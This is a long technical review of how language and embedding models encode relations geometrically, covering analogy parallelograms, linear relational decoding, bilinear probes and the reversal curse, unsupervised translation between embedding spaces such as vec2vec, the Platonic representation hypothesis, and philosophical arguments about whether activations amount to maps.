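Several papers have tried to explain why parallelograms arise from word counts. *Analogies Explained* (Allen and Hospedales, 2019) proved that parallelograms arise approximately when embeddings factorise the table of PMI values (the logarithm of how often two words co-occur relative to chance), and identified the error terms. *Contrastive Loss is All You Need to Recover Analogies as Parallel Lines* (2023) argues for a weaker pattern, in which offsets are parallel but may differ in length, and derives it from training that pulls co-occurring words together and pushes others apart.

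Korchinski and colleagues start from the words' meanings. They describe each word by a list of yes/no attributes, such as royal or female, and assume that each attribute affects co-occurrence independently. Suppose that agreeing on an attribute multiplies two words' co-occurrence by 1.5, and disagreeing multiplies it by 0.5. With two attributes, "king" and "queen" agree on one and disagree on the other, so they co-occur 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 times as often as chance. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

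PMI = −0.29 + 0.55 r r′ + 0.55 f f′

Here r is +1 if one word is royal and −1 if not, f is +1 if it is female and −1 if not, and r′ and f′ describe the other word in the same way. Apart from the constant, the expression is the inner product of points at (±0.74, ±0.74), so the four words are the corners of a square, which is a parallelogram. Attributes of different strengths give a rectangle, and further attributes give a box in more dimensions, whose faces are all parallelograms.

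Without the logarithm, multiplying out the product leaves an extra term in which royalty and femaleness are multiplied together. This term adds a component that is +1 for "man" and "queen" and −1 for "king" and "woman", so king − man + woman gives −3 in that component, while "queen" has +1. In tests on Wikipedia, embeddings built from logarithms solved analogies better than those built from the raw ratios.

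The theory also explains an earlier finding that analogies still hold when researchers delete every co-occurrence of the pairs involved, such as "king" with "queen". In the model, each word has only one partner that differs from it in gender alone, so deleting that entry leaves the rest of the word's row intact. Similarly, the months still formed a circle after Karkada and colleagues deleted their co-occurrences with one another. In a simulation with 12 attributes, the parallelograms remained when only 15% of the 4,096 possible words existed.

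Real words fit the derivation less neatly, because some, like "bank", have several meanings and some attributes apply only within a category. The derivation also covers only relations that change the same attributes in every pair, which excludes many of the relations that failed Linzen's tests.

### Many cities, one state

No single offset can take every city exactly to its state. If adding the same vector to Chicago and to Carbondale gave exactly Illinois both times, the two cities would be at the same point.

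An affine map, Ws + b, avoids this because the matrix W can discard information. Suppose the first number in a city's vector identifies its state and the second measures how far north it lies within the state. Chicago is at (3, 2), Carbondale at (3, −2) and Illinois at (4, 0). The offsets from the two cities to Illinois are (1, −2) and (1, 2), and adding their average, (1, 0), to either city's vector does not give the vector for Illinois. If W instead keeps the first number and replaces the second with 0, and b is (1, 0), the map takes both cities to Illinois. The same map takes Los Angeles, at (7, −2), to California, at (8, 0).

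Neither a vector offset nor an affine map can reverse the relation from city to state, because each gives only one output per input and a state such as Illinois has many cities. For US cities, Linzen measured 69% accuracy from city to state but 17% from state to city.

Alberto Paccanaro and Geoffrey Hinton introduced linear relational embedding in 2001. It learns a vector for each concept and a matrix W for each relation from triples such as (Chicago, is in, Illinois), so that multiplying the first concept's vector by W gives approximately the second's. Later versions add a vector b to the product. Changing the origin or axes can change the entries of W and b, but not whether some affine map takes the first concepts' vectors to the second concepts' vectors.

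### Reading the map off the model

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked whether language models behave as if they used affine maps. In a prompt such as "Miles Davis plays the", let s be the activation at the last token of the name in a middle layer, and let o be the final activation, from which the model predicts "trumpet". Many non-linear steps separate s from o.

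The researchers estimated W from the model's local derivative instead of training a probe. This derivative is a matrix of slopes, each giving the rate at which one number in o changes as one number in s changes. In one dimension, for example, the slope of s² at s = 3 is 6, so the tangent there is 6s − 9. At s = 3.1 the tangent gives 9.6, close to the true 9.61, but at s = 6 it gives 27 instead of 36. A tangent that stays accurate for distant subjects is therefore evidence that the model's calculation is nearly affine.

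Hernandez and colleagues averaged the slopes and the matching values of b over eight examples of each relation. The slopes were too shallow, so they multiplied W by a constant (2.25 for GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model). They then ran two tests on 47 relations, using only facts the model got right.

The first test was faithfulness, the share of new subjects for which Ws + b gives the same top prediction as the model. The second was causal. To make the model answer "guitar" for Miles Davis, they took the final activation o′ of a guitarist, solved for the change in s that the map says would produce it,

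Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

and added that change to the activation for Miles Davis. In place of the exact inverse, they used one that ignores directions W almost erases, because inverting those would amplify noise.

| Relation in GPT-J | Faithfulness | Causal success |
|---|---|---|
| Adjective to superlative | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Country to capital | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Athlete to sport | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Person to occupation | 0.41 | 0.55 |

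The map matched the model for most subjects in 48% of the relations. It did worst on the relation from a company to its CEO, where no linear method exceeded 6%, although GPT-J could name dozens of CEOs. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that there are too many possible names to encode linearly in one layer. A fixed offset did worse than the full map across all types of relation, even though offsets were enough to swap the roles of two names in Qin and colleagues' short family descriptions.

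The edits worked about as well as replacing s with the guitarist's own activation, so the map captures something the model uses. But the causal scores are best cases, because the researchers chose the layer and the form of the inverse for each relation to maximise them. Both tests also checked only the first token of the answer.

### Shared properties and word forms

Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, found reasons to doubt that a separate map for each relation means the model has a separate mechanism for each. The 47 matrices for GPT-J contain about 788 million numbers. A compact model with under a million numbers could generate maps for all 47 relations and predict the right answers more often than the matrices estimated from slopes. The comparison favors the compact model because it was trained directly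 on the correct answers. On new subjects from a larger set of 79 relations, its accuracy was 0.42, compared with 0.30 for always guessing the most common answer.

In the more telling experiment, Christ and colleagues applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. The maps for the stereotypical gender of occupations, university degrees and personality traits were interchangeable, with a faithfulness of about 0.65 whichever one they used. Maps whose answers were countries also worked on one another's subjects. They conclude that a map extracts a property, such as "country" or "gender", and doesn't encode the specific relation. A sharper test would use subjects with two values of the same property, such as a footballer born in one country who plays in another.

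Some of the overlap had nothing to do with meaning. The map for a word's first letter also worked for superlatives, probably because "fastest" begins with the same token as "fast". The compact model could produce maps for relations left out of its training only if those relations closely resembled ones it was trained on. Arithmetic was an exception. After training on relations such as "plus 6", the model produced maps for held-out arithmetic relations with an average faithfulness of 0.96.

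Xia and Kalita (2025), in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, compared Ws alone with Ws + b. For 14 relations between forms of a word, such as singular and plural, Ws alone matched GPT-J's answers 90% of the time, and adding b raised this only to 95%. For other relations, adding b raised the score from 40% to 61%. One reason may be that b adds the same vector for every subject, so it can make all colour words more likely when the question is about colour, but it can't select the right colour for a banana. Adding an offset to s without applying W failed on word forms. A consistent offset could still exist within one layer, because W also has to convert a middle layer's frame into the final layer's. Xia and Kalita did not test whether the maps have causal effects.

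### Bilinear maps and reversed relations

A bilinear probe takes two activations, s and o, and scores whether a relation holds between them as sᵀMo, where M is a matrix for the relation. If M leaves every vector unchanged, the score is the inner product, which is the same if we swap s and o. Other matrices can distinguish "parent of" from "child of". For example, if M has a 1 in the top right corner and zeros elsewhere, the score is 1 for s = (1, 0) and o = (0, 1), but 0 if we swap them.

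This matters for the "reversal curse", in which a model that learns "A is B's parent" can't infer that B is A's child. In *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on 1,000 invented families. For half of the families, they left out who was whose mother or father. With enough weight decay, some networks inferred the missing parents almost perfectly, while others memorised the training facts and failed.

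In a network that succeeded, a bilinear probe was over 95% accurate in the middle layers, while offsets and affine maps stayed near the chance level of one in three. The relations could also be reversed and combined through their matrices. Swapping the rows and columns of the matrix for "husband" gave a working matrix for "wife", and multiplying the matrices for "mother" and "husband" gave one for "father".

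Pretrained language models have not shown such clean algebra. In *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026) trained bilinear probes to recognise six relations between nouns, such as "is a kind of" and "is a part of", and tested them on words absent from training. They scored the probes with F1, which combines precision and recall, and subtracted the score of probes trained on random vectors. After this subtraction, no relation reached 0.30 in any model, and the best model, Llama-3.1-8B, scored 0.25 for "is a kind of" and 0.10 for synonyms. The probes rarely gave consistent answers when the two words were swapped. Probes trained only on direct links in the taxonomy also did worse the further apart two words were. This task was harder than recalling invented families, because the probes had to find one rule for nouns of every kind.

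### Where the facts are

A map estimated from eight musicians contains no information about which instrument a ninth plays. If it gives the right answer, that information must already be in the ninth musician's activation. Hernandez and colleagues found that the maps worked poorly on a name's initial embedding, so the layers between the embedding and that activation must add the fact. A successful map therefore shows how the model can read out a fact, but not which weights store it or how the early layers retrieve it. A map can also fail when the fact is present, as in the CEO example.

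The maps can also recover facts that are missing from the model's output. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J 11,891 prompts that repeated a falsehood, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then had it complete the same sentence. The model's answer was correct for 2% of the prompts, while the map's top prediction was correct for 54%.

Editing a fact tests whether the model connects it to others. Kim and colleagues adjusted a single layer's weights to change who the network named as one woman's husband, then checked whether it also named the new husband as her children's father. Networks without the reversal curse usually did, while the others almost never did. Across networks, the accuracy of the bilinear probe accounted for 94% of the variation in how well edits spread, although weight decay might have improved both separately. Edits spread best when made in layers 1 to 4, while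 the bilinear structure was clearest in layers 6 to 9, which suggests that the early layers build the representation that later layers use.

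## Translating between embedding spaces without paired examples

With enough known pairs, it is easy to learn a map from each item's vector in one model to the same item's vector in another. The problem is harder when a researcher has two clouds of vectors from different models and doesn't know which vectors match. The researcher can then use only the shape of each cloud, meaning how its vectors lie relative to one another. If translation still works, the two models must arrange items in similar ways.

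### Alignment with known pairs

Orthogonal Procrustes alignment takes two models' vectors for the same items, xᵢ and yᵢ, with each set centred on zero, and finds the rotation or reflection W that minimises Σ‖Wxᵢ − yᵢ‖². Because W leaves lengths unchanged, this is the same as maximising Σ yᵢ · Wxᵢ. Singular value decomposition factors the matrix Σ yᵢxᵢᵀ into USVᵀ, where U and V are rotations or reflections and S only stretches. Removing S gives W = UVᵀ.

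Suppose (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) should go to (0, 2), (0, −2), (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Multiplying each target, written as a column, by its source, written as a row, and adding the four products gives a matrix that stretches the plane by 8 horizontally and 2 vertically, then turns it a quarter turn anticlockwise. Removing the stretch leaves the quarter turn, which takes all four points to their partners.

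W can't change any distance, so it fits well only if the two clouds already have nearly the same shape. A general linear map could also stretch one cloud to fit the other.

### Matching by shape alone

Without pairs, a method has to find the matches as well as the map. Gromov–Wasserstein matching, which Facundo Mémoli set out in 2011, uses only the distances within each cloud. Let D hold the distances among n items in the first cloud and D′ those among m items in the second. The method looks for a table of weights T, in which Tᵢⱼ is how much of item i it assigns to item j, that minimises

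Σ (Dᵢₖ − D′ⱼₗ)² Tᵢⱼ Tₖₗ

The sum covers every i, j, k and l. The weights in T can't be negative, and they add up to 1/n in each row and 1/m in each column. A term is large when i is matched to j and k to l, but the distance from i to k differs from the distance from j to l. The sum uses no distances between points in different clouds, so the clouds can have any orientation and even different numbers of dimensions.

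For two triangles with sides 3, 4 and 5, only one of the six one-to-one matchings between their corners makes every term zero. Two sets of twenty items have about 2.4 quintillion matchings, so programs search for a good one without checking them all.

This method fails on symmetric point clouds, however good the search is. The corners of one square can be matched with those of another in 24 ways, and eight of these (four rotations and four reflections) preserve every distance. The objective is zero for all eight, so it can't identify the correct one. Adding a fifth point at the same place in both squares, away from the mirror lines, leaves only one distance-preserving matching. Twelve months spaced evenly around a circle have 24. Translation without pairs therefore depends on irregularities that both clouds share.

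### Translating words

In 2013 Tomas Mikolov, Quoc Le and Ilya Sutskever reported that word embeddings have similar arrangements in different languages, even in English and Vietnamese. They used 5,000 translated words to learn a linear map between languages. In *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (2017), Conneau, Lample and colleagues learned a map without a dictionary, starting from embeddings trained separately on each language's Wikipedia. They used adversarial training, in which a network called a discriminator learns to tell mapped English vectors from Spanish ones, for example, while the map is trained to make them indistinguishable. They then built a dictionary from frequent words that were each other's nearest neighbours across the two languages, and used it to refine the map with Procrustes alignment.

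They also had to correct for hubs, which are vectors that lie close to many others and so turn up as false translations. To do this, they score a possible translation by doubling its cosine similarity to the mapped word, then subtracting the average similarity of each of the two vectors to its ten nearest neighbours in the other language.

The method chose the right Spanish word from 200,000 candidates 81.7% of the time, compared with 81.4% for a map trained on a dictionary of 5,000 words. It did worse than that map on Russian (44.0% against 51.7%) and Chinese (32.5% against 42.7%).

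Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2018), in *A robust self-learning method for fully unsupervised cross-lingual mappings of word embeddings*, replaced the adversarial step with a direct comparison of shapes. For each word, they made a sorted list of its similarities to the other words in its own language. If the two clouds had exactly the same shape, "two" and the Italian "due" would have identical lists. This method would also fail on a symmetric cloud, such as the corners of a square, because every point would have the same list. The first English–Italian dictionary was only 0.52% accurate, but that was enough to start from. The program then alternated between fitting a map and building a new dictionary, at first ignoring a random 90% of the possible pairs to avoid getting stuck in a poor solution.

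All ten runs succeeded for each language tested, with an average accuracy of 48.1% for Italian and 32.6% for Finnish. On the same embeddings, the adversarial method succeeded in at most three of ten runs for Italian and none for Finnish.

### Distant languages and different corpora

*On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić, 2018) tested the adversarial method on more languages and compared it with a map that started from words spelled the same in both languages, such as many names.

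| Languages | No pairs | Identically spelled words |
|---|---|---|
| English–Spanish | 81.9% | 82.6% |
| English–Turkish | 32.7% | 39.2% |
| English–Greek | 0.1% | 43.0% |
| English–Finnish | 0.1% | 28.0% |
| English–Estonian | 0.0% | 31.5% |
| Estonian–Finnish | 29.6% | 24.4% |

Even English–Spanish accuracy fell to zero when the researchers trained the Spanish embeddings with a different algorithm. It was also close to zero when the two languages' texts came from different fields, such as parliamentary debates and medical documents.

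A score of zero often meant that the search had failed to find a match that existed. The identically spelled words led to a usable map for Finnish, and about one adversarial run in ten on Greek, Finnish and Estonian did as well as the runs on Turkish. The clouds do differ in shape, though. Søgaard and colleagues took ten samples of frequent English nouns and linked each noun to its nearest neighbours, and only one of the graphs had the same structure as the graph of the Spanish translations.

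Shortening the word vectors from 300 numbers to 40 made the distant languages easier to translate. Accuracy rose to 15.3% for Finnish, though it fell to 50.3% for Spanish. Li, Luo and colleagues (2020) reduced the dimensions iteratively in *A Simple and Effective Approach to Robust Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*. They reached 14% to 56% accuracy between English and four distant languages, including Japanese, without losing accuracy on similar languages.

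In *Do We Really Need Fully Unsupervised Cross-Lingual Embeddings?*, Vulić, Glavaš and colleagues (2019) found that fully unsupervised methods scored zero for 87 of 210 language pairs and never beat the same procedure when it started from 500 to 1,000 known translation pairs.

Some of the mismatch comes from insufficient training. *Are All Good Word Vector Spaces Isomorphic?* (Vulić, Ruder and Søgaard, 2020) reports that when Spanish embeddings were trained on only as much text as a low-resource language has, they were as hard to align with English as Quechua embeddings, even with a starting dictionary. Differences between languages still mattered, but embeddings needed enough text before they took on a similar shape.

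### Relative representations

Another way to compare two models is to describe each item by its similarity to a few reference items, called anchors. Luca Moschella and colleagues introduced these relative representations in 2022. Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, writes the description of an item z as

r(z) = [cos(E(z), E(a₁)), …, cos(E(z), E(aₖ))]

where E(z) is the model's vector for z and a₁ to aₖ are the anchors. Rotating the whole cloud doesn't change these numbers, so two models with the same shape give "dog" the same list, and no map between them needs training.

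However, each position in the two lists has to refer to the same anchor. If "dog" has a similarity of 0.8 to "cat" and 0.3 to "car", a second model whose anchors are in an unknown order might give 0.3 and 0.8. Relative representations therefore still need some paired examples. Artetxe and colleagues avoided this requirement by sorting the similarities, but a sorted list no longer shows which word each similarity belongs to.

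### vec2vec

Text embedding models turn a passage into one vector, which lets search software find passages with similar meanings. Two collections of passages, unlike two vocabularies, may have no items in common. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presented vec2vec, which translates one model's vectors into another's without paired examples.

An adapter A₁ converts a vector u from the first model into a shared space, a network T processes it there, and an adapter B₂ converts the result into the second model's space. The translation is B₂(T(A₁(u))). The other direction uses A₂, the same T and B₁. Training combines four kinds of loss:

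- Adversarial losses penalise translations that discriminators can tell from real vectors, both in the target space and in the shared space.
- A reconstruction loss penalises vectors that change when they go into the shared space and back to their own model.
- A cycle-consistency loss does the same for vectors translated into the other model and back.
- A vector space preservation loss keeps the inner products between translated vectors consistent with those in the target space.

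The reconstruction and cycle losses can't identify the right match by themselves. A translator that swapped cats with cars in one direction and swapped them back in the other would satisfy both. For one pair of models, GTE and GTR, accuracy fell from 91% to zero when Jha and colleagues removed the cycle loss, the preservation loss or the discriminators in the shared space.

Each translator was trained on a million passages per model, all from a dataset of search queries and Wikipedia answers, with no passage in both models' sets. Accuracy is the share of translated vectors that were closer to the target model's vector for the same passage than to its vector for any other. The table gives the range of accuracies for five models, three of which (GTE, E5 and Stella) are built on BERT.

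| Test texts | Candidates | Different base models | Both built on BERT | Both built on BERT, no translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and Wikipedia answers | 8,192 | 82–100% | 99–100% | 99–100% |
| Tweets | 800 | 53–100% | 91–100% | 89–100% |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 1–60% | 46–100% | 59–100% |

The evidence for vec2vec is in the third column, because untranslated vectors from different base models almost never matched. Vectors from the models built on BERT were already compatible before translation, and translating them sometimes made the matches worse. Medical records were much harder to match than tweets, although even the worst translator ranked the right record well above chance on average.

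Gromov–Wasserstein matching did poorly on the same task, despite being given an easier version in which both clouds came from the same texts. When the two models had different base models, the right answer had an average rank between about 2,660 and 3,890 out of 8,192, where chance gives 4,096. The average cosine similarity between the translated and correct vectors was still as high as 0.85. Dar points out that all vectors from one model share a large average component, which makes any two of them look similar. Accuracy and rank are therefore better measures than cosine here.

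Training was unstable. In a test with different base models, only 3 of 15 runs reached 80% accuracy in the time allowed. Jha and colleagues reported the best of several runs for their main results. Someone without pairs would need a way to recognise a good run. Conneau and colleagues had used the average similarity between supposed translations to do this.

### Information in translated embeddings

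Companies often store text embeddings in databases, and someone who steals only the vectors may be able to learn about the texts without the model that produced them. Jha and colleagues tested this by translating vectors into the space of a model they could run. For each tweet, they chose from 19 topics the one whose vector was closest to the translated vector. The chosen topic was correct for 24% to 38% of tweets, about as often as when they used the target model's own embeddings.

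Translated embeddings of medical records revealed less. For each record, the researchers listed the ten disease descriptions, out of 2,673, with the closest embeddings. After translation between different base models, the list included a correct description for 9% to 36% of records. The range was 3% to 20% without translation, and the figure was at least 76% with a model's own embeddings.

They also used an existing program to reconstruct text from translated vectors of 50 emails from Enron, the defunct energy company. For the best pairs of models, GPT-4o judged that the reconstruction leaked information about 80% of the emails. The test was lenient because revealing "any information" counted as a leak. Still, some reconstructions contained names, dates and financial details.

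### A linear successor

In October 2025, Dar showed that a nearly orthogonal linear map could do the same job:

1. Centre both clouds and rescale every vector to length 1.
2. Sort each cloud into 20 clusters and match the clusters by the similarities between their centres. Do this 30 times with different clusterings.
3. Use the matched centres as anchors, and give every vector a relative representation.
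4. Pair each vector in the first cloud with the average of the 50 vectors in the second whose relative representations are most similar, and fit a map by Procrustes alignment.
5. Apply the map, find new neighbours and fit again, many times. Then make one last correction with 500 clusters.

The second step maximises Σ Sᵢⱼ S′π(i)π(j), where S and S′ are the two tables of similarities and π is the matching. This is equivalent to minimising the squared differences between the tables, as in one-to-one Gromov–Wasserstein matching. Dar suggests that the step succeeds because 20 stable landmarks are far easier to match than thousands of separate vectors.

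Accuracy was between 96% and 100% for all 20 combinations of source and target, although one pair of models needed 30 clusters. Each run used about 26,000 passages per model and took less than ten minutes on a CPU, whereas vec2vec took one to seven days on a GPU.

This is better evidence of a shared shape than vec2vec's results, because vec2vec's non-linear networks could have reshaped one cloud to fit the other. But the shapes are far from identical. After centring, the average cosine between a translated vector and its target was 0.49 to 0.71, and a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60°. Unrelated vectors in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so a translation that is 60° off can still be closer to its target than to any other candidate.

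### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that well-trained models converge on the same representation of the world, even if they have different architectures or some learn from images and others from text. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances. Park's city networks partly fit this hypothesis, because they became more alike when each learned two tasks instead of one.

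Jha and colleagues defend what they call a strong version of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. In this version, networks with the same training objective and the same kind of data converge so closely that a translation between them can be learned without paired examples. This is a stronger claim about what convergence makes possible, but it covers fewer models because it doesn't include convergence between image models and text models.

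The translations support it for text embedding models, but both sets of embeddings always came from the same dataset, so they covered a similar mix of topics. English–Spanish word translation failed when the two sets of texts came from different fields, and the same might happen here.

Similarity scores that rise with model size are weaker evidence of convergence. According to Gideoni and colleagues, a 2026 paper by Fabian Gröger and colleagues found that confounders can make models appear to converge. For example, wider networks can get higher similarity scores just because they are wider.

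### Images and captions

In October 2026, Gideoni and colleagues challenged the claim that image and text models converge. A distance-preserving linear map between two models can fit every item if and only if each pair of items has the same inner product in both models.

Photographs and their captions provide many such pairs. Two photographs of small birds on branches had nearly identical captions, with a cosine similarity of 0.97, but the similarity between the images was −0.06. A photograph of a street with red buses and one of an old building with a spire had an image similarity of 0.96 and a caption similarity of 0.44. Image and caption similarity differed by more than 0.4 for about 2% of pairs.

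Taken strictly, this rules out an isometry between almost any two real models, since even two text models produce slightly different similarities. It is more useful to ask how large the mismatch is and what it prevents.

A linear map that can stretch distances needs only that every weighted sum of vectors that equals zero in the first model also equals zero in the second. Gideoni and colleagues tested this with 15,455 analogies among 746 concepts, using pictures of each concept for the vision models. The right answer was among the top ten more than 75% of the time for text models and less than 45% of the time for vision models. The researchers conclude that no linear map can preserve the concepts, which goes too far because real analogies are only approximate. With at least 746 numbers per vector, a linear map could fit every concept by memorising it, much as a probe can fit shuffled labels.

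Another of their experiments tested for memorisation, which would make a map fail on new concepts. They connected a vision model trained only on images to a language model with 7 billion parameters, using image–text pairs that left out certain concepts, such as pizza and umbrellas. Each model had already learned these concepts separately. The combined model named them in 21.5% of test images, compared with 87.3% when the pairs included them. If the two spaces had had the same shape, learning to connect the other concepts should have been enough to connect these too.

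Gideoni and colleagues expect the mismatch to persist in larger models because it comes from the data. The caption "green" doesn't specify the shade, so no map could recover it. A defender of the hypothesis could reply that fuller descriptions would narrow the gap. Gideoni and colleagues accept that the hypothesis is probably true in a weaker form, with only partial convergence, and their larger vision models did slightly better on the analogies.

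Jha and colleagues translated caption vectors from a text model into the space of CLIP, which represents both images and text. When they used the translated vectors to search 5,000 photographs, the right one ranked in the top 16 in 23% of cases, compared with 75% for CLIP's own caption vectors and 0.3% by chance. But CLIP learned from images paired with captions, so this doesn't show that a model trained only on images would converge with one trained only on text.

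## Whether relational geometry counts as a map

Text embedding models share enough structure for researchers to translate between them without paired examples, but it doesn't follow that either model contains a map of anything. The argument that relational geometry amounts to a map, even when a coordinate probe fails, goes like this:

1. A map represents by preserving relations among the things it maps.
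2. A network's activations preserve such relations.
3. The match isn't trivial.
4. The network uses the match.
5. So the activations are a map, even if nobody can read coordinates from them.

The curve of years in GPT-2 and the circle of months in several models support the second premise for some relations, but the other steps are harder to establish.

### What maps do with relations

Swoyer (1991), in *Structural representation and surrogative reasoning*, argued that when a representation shares a thing's structure, people can reason about the thing by working on the representation. For example, someone can measure the distance to the coast by laying a thread along the roads on a map, without driving there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* gives the example of an X-ray picture, which provides information about a patient's bones in the same indirect way.

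Camp (2018), in *Why Maps are Not Propositional*, asks how a map differs from a list of sentences about the same places. The main difference is that moving one mark on a map necessarily changes its relation to every other mark, whereas someone who corrects one sentence in a list can forget to correct the others, leaving the list inconsistent. Camp quotes the philosopher Michael Rescorla, who wrote in 2009 that a map's geometric structure isn't just another item to list alongside its markers and coordinates.

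Camp accepts that a map in a computer or a brain need not be laid out in space. It must have the function of representing something with spatial structure, and changes to the relations among its parts must automatically produce matching changes in what it represents.

Any set of vectors meets half of Camp's standard automatically, because moving one city's activation changes its distance to all the others. The network's answers must also change to match. After Qin and colleagues edited a model's memory of a family, its answers no longer fitted a single family tree, so by that standard the edit corrected one sentence in a list rather than changing a map. Qin and colleagues still compare the model's organisation to a cognitive map, in a looser sense than Camp's, because it separates a family's structure from the names in it and so works for new names.

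Philosophers also disagree about whether shared structure is enough for representation. Robert Cummins argued in 1996 that it is, and that use only determines what the representation is aimed at. On this view, a street plan of Leeds still represents Leeds when a tourist consults it in York, and it is wrong there because it doesn't match York's streets. *Scientific representation: against similarity and isomorphism* argues instead that shared structure is a common means of representing things but isn't what makes something a representation. One reason is that a town matches its street plan as well as the plan matches the town, yet the town doesn't represent the plan. For scientific models, the scientists' purposes can explain why the model represents its target and not the reverse. Activations have no such users, so if use matters, it has to be use by the rest of the network.

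### Newman's objection

In 1927 Bertrand Russell argued that perception tells us about the structure of the physical world and little else. The mathematician Max Newman replied in 1928 that this would be almost no knowledge, because any collection with enough members can have any structure. For example, we can assign four random vectors to Paris, Berlin, Madrid and Rome, and call two vectors "linked" if their cities are less than 1,100 km apart. The Paris vector is then linked to the Berlin and Madrid vectors, and there are no other links. These links match the geography only because we used the distances between the cities to define them.

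Distance matrices avoid the crudest form of this problem. The definition of Euclidean distance doesn't mention cities, and random vectors would normally fail a shuffle test. But the problem can return when researchers choose a distance after seeing the data, or train a flexible map to find one. Denis Sutter and colleagues raised a modern version in 2025, which Wurgaft and colleagues discuss. Researchers often explain a network by matching its activations to the variables of a simpler algorithm, but if the matching can be arbitrarily complex, it can succeed without explaining anything.

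The usual reply is that a relation counts only if the system's own processing responds to it. Nicholas Shea developed this idea in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018). One of his examples is the rat's place cells, neurons that each fire when the rat is in a particular place. Cells for nearby places tend to activate one another, and the rat seems to use the resulting sequences to plan routes. The cells' tendency to activate one another is the relation that counts, regardless of where they lie in the brain. In a transformer, later layers take weighted sums of activations and compare vectors by inner products. The invented links between the four vectors don't affect either operation.

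This reply makes the third premise depend on the fourth. Artiga (2026) uses "structuralism" for the view that exploiting a structural match makes something a paradigm case of representation and distinguishes it from a detector, such as a smoke alarm. If a network has a separate, unrelated marker for every country, each marker is also a detector, because a marker can indicate France without its relation to the other markers indicating anything.

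*Structural representations* defends a causal version of the claim, in which similarity of structure is a "fuel of success". It relies on an interventionist account of causation, so if structural similarity helps a system succeed, reducing that similarity should make the system perform worse.

### Steering along a curve

In May 2026, Wurgaft and colleagues came close to such a test in Llama 3.1 8B. They had found that distances along a curve of activations matched distances along a curve of the model's answers. An answer here is a list of probabilities, one for each day of the week, for example. They measured the distance between two lists p and q as

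d(p, q) = √(½ Σ(√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²)

This Hellinger distance is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists with no outcome in common. An answer with all its probability on Tuesday is therefore as far from one with all its probability on Wednesday as from one with all its probability on Friday. Adding up the distances between many small steps along the curve of answers avoids this limit, so Friday can be further from Tuesday than Wednesday is.

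To test whether the curve of activations affects the model's answers, researchers replaced its activation with each of 50 points along a path from one day's average activation to another's. One path followed the curve, and the other was a straight line, which is the usual way to steer a model. Along the curve, the probability moved through the days in order. Along the straight line, it jumped between nonadjacent days, and near the middle unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any day.

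If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, the straight line from Monday to Thursday passes close to the centre. Its midpoint is 0.81 from the nearest days, Tuesday and Wednesday, while the midpoint of the shorter arc from Monday to Thursday is only 0.45 from them. The straight path goes through states that don't correspond to any day.

The researchers also measured how far, on average, the answers along each path strayed from the curve of normal answers. They then worked backwards from a path along the curve of answers, searching for activations that would produce it, and used R² to measure how well the path of those activations fitted the curve of activations.

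| Task | Straying, curved path | Straying, straight path | R², path found from answers | R², straight path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The curved path deviated about 2.8 times less on average. The backward search is a useful check because it targeted the answers rather than the shape of the activations, although the fit for ages was poor.

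The same approach worked in two dimensions. When a prompt contained a random walk over a 5-by-5 grid of words, steering along one axis of the fitted surface changed the row but barely changed the column. Distances along the surface correlated at 0.99 with distances between the model's answers, compared with 0.90 for straight-line distances.

Modell and colleagues suggest that a network might bend a line because a linear readout of a straight line can only rise or fall along it. If a second dimension holds z², where z is the position along the line from 0 to 1, a linear readout can compute 4z − 4z², which is 1 in the middle and 0 at both ends. The next layer could then single out the middle of a century. The bend may therefore make the information easier to use, even though straight-line distances no longer match differences in time.

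These experiments support the fourth premise, but only for the last steps of the calculation. The language tasks used layer 28 of 32, where the activation may already contain the answer. The results show that the remaining layers respond to positions along the curve, but not that the model used the circle of days to work out that Friday comes four days after Monday. Wurgaft and colleagues list controlling such intermediate steps as future work. Some of the curve's advantage may also come from staying close to activations the model normally produces.

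A further experiment used a small network that predicts video frames of a car in a valley. Distances between outputs correlated at 0.99 with distances along the curve of activations, but at only 0.06 with straight-line distances. The high correlation partly results from how the researchers calculated these outputs, which were probabilities based on distances between activations. The predicted frames are better evidence, because steering the activations in a straight line made the car blur and then jump to its destination, while steering them along the curve moved it smoothly up the hill.

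Steering also moves the network's state within the layout without changing the layout. To test the match directly, researchers would have to distort the layout, for example by moving Wednesday between Friday and Saturday in an early layer, and check whether the network made the errors they would expect from that change in sums about days.

### Good directions from an impossible street map

A network can also navigate well without a consistent layout. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on directions for taxi trips in Manhattan. Each example gave a start, a destination and the turns between them. The models almost always proposed legal turns, and a probe could usually tell which intersection they had reached.

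Vafa and colleagues then checked whether the models treated different routes to the same intersection as equivalent. If two such routes also have the same destination, any continuation that is legal after one is legal after the other. Models trained on the shortest routes often accepted a continuation after one route and rejected it after the other. The street map that the researchers reconstructed from the models' directions contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. Forcing a detour at 1% of turns reduced the share of successful trips from nearly 100% to about two thirds, though a model trained on random routes performed much better with detours.

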